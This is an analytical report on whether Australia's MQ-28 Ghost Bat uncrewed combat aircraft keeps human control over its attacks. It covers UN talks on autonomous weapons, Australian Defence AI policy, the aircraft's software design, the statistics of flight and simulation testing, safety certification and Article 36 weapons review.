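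The campaigners do not specify how much information or how many seconds are enough. In the same discussion, the United States objected that states understand such terms differently, and it preferred to spell out legal rules and specific measures. Article 36 partly conceded the point, describing meaningful human control as an "overarching shorthand" that gets its substance from more specific obligations. Anyone applying the test to the Ghost Bat therefore has to set some thresholds and should state them.

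Ireland suggested that a weapon used over the open sea, where few civilians are present, might need less direct control. Human Rights Watch answered that once a weapon exists, it is likely to spread or be misused, wherever its makers meant it to operate. That risk is a reason to restrict the weapon by treaty, but it does not show that people lacked control over a particular attack at sea. It is still a reasonable worry about the Ghost Bat, because the aircraft's official role has widened quickly.

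### The expert group's text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, revised a "rolling text" as talks went on. Its central phrase for most of that time was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia supported the phrase in 2025 as a compromise. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase.

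Changes between drafts would affect how the text applies to a Ghost Bat. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 version included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without such judgement and control. A year later, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have states refrain from making or acquiring systems that cannot comply with the law of war, and keep existing ones only in minimum numbers, for training and for developing countermeasures.

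In January 2026 the chair moved the phrase about judgement and control from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move fits Australia's claim that human control is not already a separate legal duty, but it also makes the phrase look more like a new duty.

The January draft also put the word "identify" back into the description of an autonomous weapon, which then covered systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. Austria had warned in 2025 that including this word would mean only one of the chair's five examples of loitering munitions counted as an autonomous weapon. The same problem could arise on an area patrol if an operator declared everything in a block of airspace hostile. The software might then attack whatever it detected there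 without identifying anything, and a government could claim that the rules did not apply. The ICRC argued that identification and selection usually happen in a single process, in which case the rules would still apply. The chair added a subparagraph to address the concern.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting a few days later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, describes how people exercise them, and sets out measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Those measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

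In the last week of the talks, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Stop Killer Robots had told delegates earlier in the year that an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects depends on those last four qualities. The final text keeps understanding as a goal but omits the properties that would help an outsider check it. Removing the references to design is also awkward for Australia, whose own account of control starts well before a weapon enters service.

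Under this text, the people who use a Ghost Bat would have to understand what it is likely to do and exercise judgement and some form of control. Whether someone must judge each target is open to dispute. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control. On those readings, an area patrol could meet the standard. Austria, which had accepted the same text, told the meeting that humans must always remain in control.

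### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's members began their five-yearly Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Before it opened, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). By September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting talks on a set of rules.

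That proposal failed. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument, without committing to make it binding (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

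The members still decide by consensus, and their 2028 deadline falls in the year the RAAF plans to bring the Ghost Bat into service. Even if the talks succeed, a protocol would bind governments only after they ratified it. Australia will therefore probably field the aircraft under current law, including its duty to review new weapons.

### Australia's record and its critics

Australia was not among the seven states that proposed negotiations, and it has resisted a new treaty for years, mainly arguing that it is too early. In August 2021 Defence told Josh Wilson MP that a ban or a new legal framework was premature because of "a lack of consensus and understanding of the technology", according to McNabb's *Australia’s Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy* (2021). In 2023 Australia told the UN General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" for negotiating a binding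 instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Defence's reason has since weakened because the expert group has agreed on the elements of an instrument, though states still disagree about whether those elements should become law.

Australia has been willing to write rules down when they follow from existing law. In March 2023 it joined the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the expert group. The articles would prohibit, for example, systems designed to attack civilians or to cause civilian harm that would always be excessive. They would not require a person to approve each attack, so a Ghost Bat on an area patrol could comply with them.

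Australia's votes in the General Assembly fit the same pattern. It supported the 2023 resolution, which expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the follow-up in 2024. A government can vote for both and still oppose a treaty. SafeGround says Australia was among the states that tried to narrow the scope of the 2024 text. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. The total does not show how Australia voted.

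Australia's working paper of November 2025 proposed no standard of human control. The convention's annual meeting that month lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, so Australia put its statement in writing. Australia (2025) condemned "obstructionist tactics" in the convention, said the convention was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies, and promised to do its utmost for the expert group. Its delegates' remarks in May 2025 are a better guide to its position on human control, although they come from an observer's summary.

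Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that Australia emphasizes the military benefits of autonomy and says much less about the risks. It contrasted this with Australia's part in the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and urged the government to support a rule on meaningful human control. Australia has answered that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that negotiations would be premature. This addresses the charge that the weapons are unregulated but leaves open whether Australia would later accept a binding rule on human control.

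SafeGround said the Australian delegation had rejected attempts to set limits on autonomy at the September 2021 session, and criticised it for doing so. Two months later Maria Vamvakinou, a member of parliament, called in the House for a binding international ban and for domestic rules centred on human control. The government had already argued, in Defence's reply to Wilson, that autonomous weapons could save lives by reducing casualties and collateral damage. That may be true of some systems, but it is a claim about outcomes and is compatible with the limits SafeGround wants. In 2025 Foreign Minister Penny Wong promised that machines would never make life-and-death decisions, which came closer to what the critics had asked for but did not put it into law.

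A parliamentary subcommittee heard a fuller version of the argument in 2024. The Human Rights Commission objected that Article 36 reviews lack transparency and accountability, because nobody can compel a state to carry one out or disclose the result. Defence replied that it reviews new and materially modified weapons before it acquires and uses them, and will not deploy a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. This commitment is clear, but it does not answer the objection, because outsiders still have to trust Defence's account.

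The commission also argued that software can never apply the proportionality rule, because it cannot grasp the value of human life. If so, that is a strong argument against autonomous attacks on ground targets in populated areas, but it matters much less for a fight between military jets over empty ocean, where there may be no civilian harm to weigh. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, told the subcommittee that existing law can in principle deal with new technologies, though many rules may need fresh interpretation.

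The subcommittee sided with the government. According to the Parliament of Australia, it concluded that existing law, particularly Article 36, is adequate to regulate autonomy in weapons, and that a state remains responsible when no individual can be held to account. The only reason it gave for its conclusion about the law was that it found the supporting evidence persuasive. It added that Defence would need test frameworks to verify autonomous systems, designs that reduce automation bias, and staff who understand the systems' limitations. The finding is about the law in general, so it cannot settle whether the Ghost Bat complies.

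### The tests side by side

Australia's own test is the fair way to check whether Australia does what it claims. The stricter tests show how much a favourable verdict depends on accepting Australia's definition of control. Later sections, especially those on design, orders and lost links, cover the evidence on the aircraft.

| Test | Must a person judge each target? | Limits on the mission | Supervision during the attack | One-hour area patrol |
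|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: existing law | Not necessarily | Any mix that makes each attack lawful | Depends on context | Could pass with tight limits |
| ICRC, 2021 | No, but limits must allow judgement of a specific attack | Military objectives by nature; short, small, away from civilians | Required, with time to intervene | Probably too long |
| Meaningful human control | Yes for Human Rights Watch; SafeGround allows some autonomy under strict duties | Place and duration limited, triggers understood | An informed person with time to act | Fails for Human Rights Watch; uncertain for SafeGround |
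| Expert group, September 2026 | Requires human judgement; states dispute when | Lawful use, with effects that people can understand | States dispute how much | Disputed |

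## Design: what the aircraft's software may decide

An operator directs a Ghost Bat by choosing a behaviour, a task that the aircraft's software can carry out by itself. Engineers settled much of this division of work between operator and software before the aircraft first flew, so design is an early point at which outsiders can compare Australia's account of control with the aircraft itself.

### How an operator directs the aircraft

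When Boeing rolled out the first airframe in 2020, it told journalists how the aircraft would be controlled. According to TWZ's *Everything We Learned From Boeing About Its Potentially Game-Changing Loyal Wingman Drone*, operators would direct it through a point-and-click screen rather than fly it by remote control, as a Reaper's crew does. Software would handle small navigation and tactical tasks so the operator could follow the wider battle. Boeing expected one fighter to control three or four of the aircraft, and thought larger aircraft with room for big screens could direct whole formations.

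If an operator tells a Ghost Bat to hold over an area, the software chooses its route, speed, height, spacing from other aircraft and the timing of each turn. If the operator orders an intercept, the software calculates a meeting point and updates it as the other aircraft manoeuvres. Boeing counted only four major commands in the December 2025 missile test, according to TWZ's *Boeing Details New MQ-28 Ghost Bat Features, Eyes Indo-Pacific Sales*.

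Some of the software's flying decisions affect the attack itself. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon*, reported that in the bomb test the aircraft flew to a suitable release position while trying to reduce its exposure to simulated threats. The position affects what the sensors can see of the target and how long the operator has before the weapon comes into range, so the software's choice of position can limit the operator's choices about using the weapon.

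Boeing has published less about the limits an operator can set. The closest description concerns a different Boeing aircraft, the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker for the US Navy. *Open autonomy architecture demonstrated for manned unmanned teaming* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2022) describes a demonstration in which other aircraft could send the MQ-25 on a reconnaissance mission by specifying only a search area and no-fly zones. The software checked the command against the aircraft's operating limits, planned a route and flew the search pattern. Such a check gives people some control in advance, because the software can reject an order that breaks a limit. Boeing has not said whether the Ghost Bat uses the same software, which Aurora Flight Sciences developed.

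The Ghost Bat reached this way of working in steps. On its first flight in 2021 it followed a pre-programmed route under remote supervision, according to Devitt and Copeland. In 2023 unnamed sources told the defence publication Janes that the aircraft had flown for the first time under the "autonomous behaviour" laws of its mission system, rather than under the control of a ground station at the Woomera test range. If the sources were right, this was when the software began to make choices that people had previously made for each flight. Janes also reported that the E-7A operator who controlled two Ghost Bats in the 2025 trial directed a third, simulated one.

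Official labels are a poor guide to how much the aircraft decides. In Boeing's *Advancing into the future* (2025), Jerad Hayes, chief engineer of the company's Phantom Works division, called the MQ-25 and MQ-28 "fully autonomous systems". Boeing described the bomb test, however, as having a human *in* the loop. Joyce (2025), writing for the RAAF's Air and Space Power Centre, called the Ghost Bat semi-autonomous and "human-on-the-loop", but added that it did not yet have the autonomy for lethal decisions, which leaves room for change. The Centre's *Beyond the Buzzwords* describes a later step to full autonomy that would remove the person from the decision loop entirely, and treats it as an ethical dilemma.

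### Software and sensors that each customer can change

The aircraft's mission system is the computing that handles tasks, sensors and weapons, as distinct from the computing that keeps it flying. Boeing (2025) said that it built the mission autonomy on open standards and government architectures. A government architecture is an official description of how the parts of a system connect. If the aircraft and a mission program both follow it, an air force can replace the program, including with one from another company, without redesigning the aircraft. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation procurement command, considers such an architecture key to adding mission autonomy to future uncrewed aircraft more quickly. Hayes gave a similar reason for the Ghost Bat's design, saying it would let customers insert and test other companies' autonomy software.

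Boeing's Ferguson told reporters in February 2026 that customers "can adapt their own autonomous behaviors" and add sensors and weapons with less help from Boeing than a crewed aircraft would normally require. He said the RAAF already had this arrangement. Boeing's product page, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat*, advertises "sovereign autonomy" and control over new capabilities that is independent of the company.

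The sensors can change too, because ground crew can swap the nose. In July 2026 Boeing (2026) announced that the Italian company Leonardo was supplying an infrared search and track sensor for the aircraft. Such a sensor finds other aircraft by their heat and, unlike a radar, gives off no signal that an enemy could detect. Changing the nose may also change the software. Shane Arnott, who ran the programme in 2020, told Popular Science (*Boeing’s new autonomous fighter jet has a pop-off, swappable nose*) that a customer could insert "specific hardware and software" and soon have the aircraft ready for a completely different mission.

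This openness helps Australia's argument in one respect. If human control is partly a matter of design, it helps that the country using the aircraft has a say in the design. Defence's own officers, engineers and lawyers can ask for a tighter boundary or a new lock, and Defence can have somebody write it instead of accepting whatever limits a manufacturer builds in.

It also means that the design is never final. If a software change let an aircraft that had attacked only designated targets carry out area patrols as well, people who had examined the earlier software would in effect have examined a different weapon. Boeing plans to release Block 3 features to the existing fleet gradually, according to TWZ's *Boeing’s New Larger Ghost Bat Can Carry AIM-120 AMRAAMs Internally* (2026), so aircraft may gain functions after they enter service.

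It is unclear what those functions will be. Vasile's *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat* lists "increased operational autonomy" among the Block 3 changes but does not identify any decision that would pass to the software. TWZ reported that Block 3 would be able to operate independently when no crewed aircraft controlled it, a subject Boeing's team had declined to discuss in 2020. A person could still direct the aircraft by satellite from a ground station or a ship, so "independently" does not necessarily mean without an operator.

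One way to manage frequent software changes is to keep the most important limits outside the software that changes. For the MQ-25, Aurora built a prototype that separated the functions that keep the aircraft safe in flight from its mission software. An air force could then load a new search behaviour without changing the flight controls. On an armed aircraft, a badly written behaviour could not override the weapon lock if the lock were among the protected functions, but each update might alter the lock if it were part of the mission software. Boeing has not published where the Ghost Bat's lock sits.

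### Written rules and machine learning

How well people can foresee the software's decisions depends partly on how engineers built it. For a rule-based function, programmers write down what the aircraft should do in given circumstances, such as turning back ten kilometres before a boundary. Reviewers can read the rule and work out what the aircraft will do in an untested case. For a machine-learning function, engineers supply many examples, or let a program practise in simulation, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Testers can measure how often it is right, but often cannot work out from its internal numbers what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.

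Boeing has not said which Ghost Bat functions use which method. ASME's *Drone Jet Fighter on the Rise*, published before the first flight, reported that the company had used 15 test aircraft to refine artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms for autonomous control, data fusion, object detection and collision avoidance. However, "AI" can refer to either method. In 2025 Hayes said that Boeing was integrating machine learning into "current and future defense platforms", but he was describing the company's whole range and did not specify which aircraft.

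The table shows why the answer matters more for some functions than for others. The middle columns list typical engineering options, not claims about the Ghost Bat.

| Function | A rule-based version | A machine-learning version | What is public about the Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | Calculate the shortest path around forbidden zones | Learn good routes through simulated missions | The software flies to and holds a patrol; method undisclosed |
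| Avoiding collisions | Keep a fixed distance and make a set escape turn | Learn manoeuvres from simulated near misses | Boeing tested algorithms on other aircraft before 2021 |
| Combining sensor data | Weight each sensor by its known accuracy | Learn the weights from recorded flights | Several Ghost Bats have fused and shared data; method undisclosed |
| Recognising an object | Compare its speed, size and signals with a list | Learn from labelled images or radar returns | Boeing tested object detection early on; current use undisclosed |
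| Releasing a weapon | Keep it locked until a valid approval arrives | A poor choice, because nobody could inspect the lock | Boeing says an operator must authorise release; mechanism undisclosed |

Recognising objects is the most sensitive use of machine learning in the table. If a learned program only marks objects on a screen for a person to check, its mistakes are a problem, but the person may catch them. When the same program identifies targets on an area patrol, it makes the judgement that a person would make in a designated attack, so its accuracy is the main protection for anyone it might mistake for an enemy.

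Engineers can also combine the two methods. A learned program might choose how to fly an intercept while a simple written rule blocks any turn that would take the aircraft outside its permitted area. This would suit Australia's account of control well, because people could inspect the limits without understanding every decision made inside them. Such rules would work for boundaries, speeds and heights, which software can measure directly, but would do little to enforce a limit such as "do not attack an aircraft that is trying to surrender", because the software would first have to recognise the surrender.

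### Where design leaves room for a person

Much of the Ghost Bat's autonomy, such as keeping the aircraft level, has no direct bearing on the use of force and matters little for human control. A few design choices matter far more, but there is little public information about them.

One design decision is which behaviours can end in a weapon release. Engineers could give most behaviours, such as flying in formation, searching or relaying messages, no means of firing, and confine release to a single attack behaviour that works only after an operator has designated a target. Alternatively, they could build a patrol behaviour that includes permission to attack whatever matches a list. Boeing (2025) reported that demonstrations for the RAAF had validated the aircraft's "autonomous behaviours" and that the results would carry over into Block 2, but it did not list the behaviours. Those demonstrations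 covered finding, fixing, tracking and targeting, and left the attack to a later phase.

Boeing said the Ghost Bat could not release its bomb until an operator authorised it. This is the best public evidence about the design, although it comes from the manufacturer and concerns one test. An approval could be narrow, such as one weapon against one radar track for thirty seconds, or broad, such as every hostile track in an area for an hour. Both would satisfy a rule that the aircraft never fires without approval, but only the narrow one guarantees that a person has considered the target.

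The software can attach even a narrow approval to the wrong object. When two aircraft fly close together, a tracking system may confuse them and move one aircraft's label to the other. A careful designer would have the software cancel the approval and ask the operator again whenever the track became uncertain. The operator also has to be able to withdraw an approval, since the aircraft may need time to reach a firing position after receiving it. Boeing has not published how long a Ghost Bat approval lasts or what cancels it.

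Limits on place and time raise similar problems. Keeping an aircraft inside a boundary is fairly easy, but a missile fired from inside may hit something many kilometres outside. A limit that protects an airline route therefore has to apply to the target's position and the missile's likely path as well as to the aircraft. Time limits need a clear rule for an intercept still under way when permission expires. Neither Defence nor Boeing has described how the Ghost Bat's software handles these cases.

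Finally, the value of the operator's approval depends on what the screen shows. Boeing says the aircraft can fuse data from several Ghost Bats and send the result to a crewed aircraft. Fusion usually gives the operator a more complete picture, and comparing two sensors may reveal an error in one. But the operator sees the software's interpretation of the data, so if the software merges two aircraft into one symbol, the operator may approve an attack without knowing that the second aircraft exists. A good display would show which sensors support an identification, how old the information is and the software's confidence level. Public descriptions of the E-7A operator's role do not cover these details.

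The product page advertises "trusted autonomy" that adds little to aircrews' workload. That could improve human control, because an operator who does not have to steer has more time to study a target. But it could weaken control if the air force uses that time to give each operator more aircraft.

Boeing and Defence may have good answers to these questions. Ferguson told Aviation Week that foreign customers are surprised by the aircraft's maturity because Boeing shows them "things that we can't show publicly". Secrecy about a weapon's locks and limits is partly justified, since an enemy could exploit them. Stating that an approval covers one target and expires would be much less risky, but Defence has not done so.

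### The Australian rules that apply to the design

Australia has a legal duty to review new weapons and two main documents on designing military AI responsibly. The older one is "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence", a 2021 technical report from the Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence's research arm. It groups the questions under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. It also offers developers a checklist and a table for recording ethical risks and their remedies. For larger projects, it proposes that the contractor write a plan for dealing with legal and ethical risks.

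The Method covers sensible questions for an aircraft like this one, such as who is responsible for a decision and whether anyone can reconstruct it. But Defence had not adopted it, as Devitt and Copeland noted, so contractors would have had to follow it only if their contracts required it. It was published in the year the Ghost Bat first flew, too late to shape the original concept but early enough to influence the later software. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then head of Air Force Capability, said in the same period that the ethical and legal issues had to be resolved "at the same pace" as the technology.

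The newer document, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), is binding within Defence and applies to all AI for Defence's use, from research and design to decommissioning. It requires Defence to use AI lawfully, follow a set of principles and apply controls in proportion to the risk. Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered its release on 19 March.

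Several of its provisions bear directly on the Ghost Bat's design:

- Staff must seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon, to find out whether and when it needs an Article 36 review.
- An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, must answer for the capability at each stage of its life. When the role passes to someone else, Defence must document the transfer.
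- Before handing over, the outgoing officer must communicate the technology's risks, limitations and controls.
- The relationship between what goes into the software and what comes out must be traceable.
- The software must perform reliably in well-defined uses, with provisions for failure.

The handover rule addresses the gaps between stages of the chain. If officers follow it, a commander who receives the Ghost Bat should know what its designers and testers thought it could not do. The traceability rule will be harder to apply if the aircraft relies on machine learning, and the policy does not specify how much of a learned program's workings an official must be able to explain.

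The policy is much less specific about the decision to attack. It requires an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the technology interact and how people exercise control while it operates. Examples include a human in the loop, a human on the loop, teams of people and machines, and teams of machines. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the model suits the technology. The policy does not reserve the choice of target for a person, so an officer could select a model that allows an area patrol and still comply. This is consistent with what Australia told the UN, but many people would take Wong's promise to the Security Council to mean more.

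The policy appeared five years after the first flight and three months after the missile test, when Block 2 was already in production, so it can have had only a limited effect on the aircraft so far. On its website, the Royal Australian Air Force describes the Ghost Bat as a way for Defence to investigate the level of autonomy, the use of AI and the teaming of people and machines. In other words, Australia built the aircraft partly to find out how much autonomy would meet its obligations. That is a reasonable way to learn, but it differs from the sequence in the 2019 paper, in which policy comes before design. The policy can still shape Block 3 and any new behaviour for the existing fleet.

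No published Defence document applies either set of rules to the Ghost Bat by name. The policy mentions no aircraft, and its list of related documents omits the Method. The policy covers the Ghost Bat if the aircraft's software counts as AI, and Defence could hardly deny that it does after calling the aircraft a pathfinder for integrating AI. But Defence has not named the Accountable Officer, published the control model or released a completed ethics checklist or contractor's plan. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*, the Australian government's 2024 requirement that federal agencies publish statements on their use of AI exempted Defence and the intelligence agencies.

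Defence lists parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General among its external overseers. Either could ask for the Ghost Bat's control model without asking for its source code, and a short public answer would show whether the rules require an operator to approve each target.

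## Testing, certification and legal review

Defence can test whether the Ghost Bat's software stays within the limits its designers intended. Aviation safety officials then decide whether the aircraft is safe to fly, and lawyers decide whether Australia may use it as a weapon, and on what conditions. Boeing and Defence have described the tests in general terms but have not published detailed results. No safety certificate or legal review for the aircraft is public.

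### The test record

Most of the reported testing took place in simulation. In 2023, sources told Janes that it had exceeded 17,000 hours in a simulated combat environment, where engineers assessed and then refined the autonomous behaviours. By September 2025 the total had passed 20,000 hours, according to EX2's *Boeing, RAAF prove Ghost Bat operational effectiveness* (2025). By then the real aircraft had flown 150 hours in 130 sorties, or about 70 minutes a sortie. If both reports counted the same kind of testing, most of the virtual hours were complete by 2023. Those hours tested earlier software, and each later change makes the old results a weaker guide to the current aircraft.

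The RAAF set the tasks for the main flights of 2025, which it called Capability Demonstration 2025. The flights finished in early June, about four months ahead of schedule. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) highlighted the E-7A operator's control of two Ghost Bats in a mission against an airborne target. In September Boeing said that the programme had validated five requirements, and Kadidal's *Boeing completes MQ-28 capability demonstrations* (2025) lists them. The right-hand column below lists results that would help an outsider judge human control but that neither Boeing nor the RAAF has released.

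| Requirement | Unpublished result that bears on control |
|---|---|
| Autonomous behaviours and carrying out a mission | How often the aircraft departed from an order or a set limit |
| Several aircraft operating together | Whether one person could follow what all of them were doing |
| Deployment to RAAF Base Tindal, an unfamiliar airfield | Which behaviours needed changes in a new place |
| Teaming with an E-7A | How often the operator had to correct the software |
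| Combining data from several Ghost Bats and sending it to a crewed aircraft | How often the combined picture was wrong |

The demonstrations are useful evidence because the customer, not the manufacturer, chose the tasks. But the five requirements, as Boeing described them, cover only what the aircraft can do, not what it must refuse to do, such as leave its permitted area or act on an expired order. Without the pass marks and the number of attempts, it is also impossible to tell whether the early finish reflects a very capable aircraft or fairly easy tasks.

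The 2026 flights had narrower purposes than the publicity implied. According to Dukes, Boeing wanted the three at Point Mugu to validate autonomous operations and show potential buyers that the aircraft could work from an allied base. Range staff limited the risk with safety procedures, certified equipment and agreed airspace, which are sensible precautions that crews on a wartime patrol would not have.

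The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit led the Ghost Bat flights from the island of Rota during Valiant Shield, from 21 June to 1 July. In *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*, Tran (2026) reported that the unit's objective was to learn what it takes to deploy and sustain such aircraft in austere places. Tran mentioned multiple sorties, but did not say how many there were, and lessons from "both successes and failures", but did not describe the failures. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield* had announced defensive and offensive missions against other aircraft, with a human in the loop for all critical decisions.

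Boeing's defence chief, Steve Parker, said afterwards that the company had "proven that it's combat capable", according to a release in Joint Forces News, *Boeing MQ-28 Participates in VALIANT SHIELD 2026* (2026). The exercise shows that a team can operate the aircraft from a small island alongside F-35s, radar aircraft and other crewed types. It adds little evidence about control over attacks, because neither the US Air Force nor Boeing described what the operators and the software decided in the mock fights. It also involved few Australian decisions, since Australian aviators attended the US-led Ghost Bat flights as observers, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Debuts In Large Force Combat Exercise* (2026).

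### What a run of successful trials can prove

A short run of successful trials is weak evidence of reliability. If a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the result of one trial does not affect the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system with a 10% failure rate would succeed ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so ten successes cannot rule out that failure rate.

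To find the rates that a clean run *can* rule out, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in 20.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
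|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| about 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Testers need 299 trials without a failure to keep the bound at 1%, or 473 trials if one fails.

On this arithmetic, the missile shot of December 2025, taken alone, is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%. This does not show that the Ghost Bat would usually miss. The AIM-120 has a long record on other aircraft, and the engineers had presumably tested the parts separately. Confidence in the system has to come from that evidence, because one shot adds very little to an estimate of how often the whole system works.

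It also matters what counts as a failure. A weapons engineer might mean a miss, while someone assessing human control would worry more about a hit on the wrong aircraft. A trial is evidence against that error only if the software had a chance to make it. If the aircraft never encounters an airliner in testing, the tests do not show that it would avoid attacking one. The 130 sorties flown by September 2025 therefore do not establish a 2.3% upper bound on the rate of mistaken attacks, because they included early flights on pre-programmed routes, with different software and no targets to choose between.

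An air force might reasonably want a misidentification rate below one in 1,000 before allowing an area patrol. Demonstrating that would take almost 3,000 trials without a misidentification. At one trial per sortie and the Ghost Bat's average sortie rate over its first four and a half years, those trials would take about a century.

### What simulation adds and what it assumes

Simulation is the practical way around that number. Engineers can run the same intercept thousands of times, changing only the weather or the enemy's speed. They can also send an airliner through the patrol area at the worst possible moment, which no test range would allow with a live missile. If each of the 20,000 virtual hours had contained one independent test of identification, and the software had passed them all, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.015%.

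However, that bound would apply only to the simulated world, where radar echoes follow equations that engineers wrote and enemies follow scripts or programs. If the simulation leaves out a kind of radar clutter that occurs on one real mission in 50, and the software always misidentifies an aircraft in that clutter, the true failure rate is at least 2%, over a hundred times the bound from the simulation. Another 20,000 virtual hours would not reveal the problem, because none of them would include the clutter.

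A fairly small number of flights can reveal it. In conditions like those of real missions, 150 flights would have about a 95% chance of meeting the clutter at least once. Flight tests are therefore most valuable as a check on the simulation. Engineers predict in the simulator what the aircraft will do, then fly the mission and compare the results. If they match closely over many varied flights, engineers have good reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but less reason to trust it in conditions nobody has flown in. Boeing has not published such a comparison.

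An enemy will also try tricks that neither the simulation nor the flights included. The Australian Government acknowledged in *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025) that AI may be vulnerable to hostile interference and "poses new challenges" for testing, evaluation and certification. RAND Australia, a policy research body, told the subcommittee in 2024 that such systems can act in unpredicted ways because the interactions between their parts are complex and often opaque, according to the Parliament of Australia.

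### The safety certificate

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) decides whether a military aircraft's design is safe to fly. It first agrees a list of design requirements, called the type certification basis. According to DASA's *Certified Category UAS*, the authority issues a Military Type Certificate, or a restricted version, if the evidence shows that an uncrewed aircraft in the certified category meets these requirements. It must also approve every major change to the design. Defence has not announced a certificate for the Ghost Bat, or said whether the operational aircraft will need one.

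The Royal Air Force's Protector, a large remotely piloted aircraft, gives an idea of what such a certificate involves. Its manufacturer, GA-ASI, announced in *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) that British officials had certified it on 29 April 2025 as safe to fly without geographic restrictions, even over populous areas. The company's engineers had produced over 140,000 pages of technical data, according to European Security & Defence's *RAF Protector RG Mk1 gets MTC* (2025), and a named officer holds the certificate.

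A certificate like this protects people under the flight path from a crash. It would also be some evidence of human control over the Ghost Bat, since software that reliably keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace serves both purposes. But DASA could find the aircraft safe to fly even if its software mistook an airliner for a bomber. Lawyers decide whether the weapon can comply with the law of war.

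### How Australia reviews weapons

The Article 36 duty to check a new weapon against international law applies in peacetime and begins as soon as a state starts studying the weapon. More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). Australia is one of those countries. It cannot simply accept Boeing's assurance that the Ghost Bat is lawful, because a state that buys a weapon has to make its own assessment.

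Australia presented its review procedure to the UN expert group in 2018 in a working paper, "The Australian Article 36 Review Process". Defence has since changed its method to deal with autonomy, so newer material is a better guide to how its lawyers would review a Ghost Bat. Colonel Damian Copeland, Defence's director of operations and international law and co-author of Devitt's 2021 study, explained the changes in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024).

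He described four steps in a traditional review. First, lawyers decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare, and so needs a review. Second, they check whether any treaty or other rule specifically bans or restricts it. Third, they ask whether it would break a general prohibition, for example because it causes unnecessary suffering or cannot avoid indiscriminate effects. Finally, they may apply national policy that is stricter than the law.

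Defence's revised guide keeps these steps and adds a "functional review" for new technology, which examines whether the software can carry out its part of an attack lawfully. Copeland said in March 2024 that Defence would trial the review for 12 to 24 months. The missile test and the order for six more Block 2 aircraft, both in December 2025, fell within that period. The Ghost Bat would have been an obvious case for the trial, but Defence has not said whether it was included and has not published the results.

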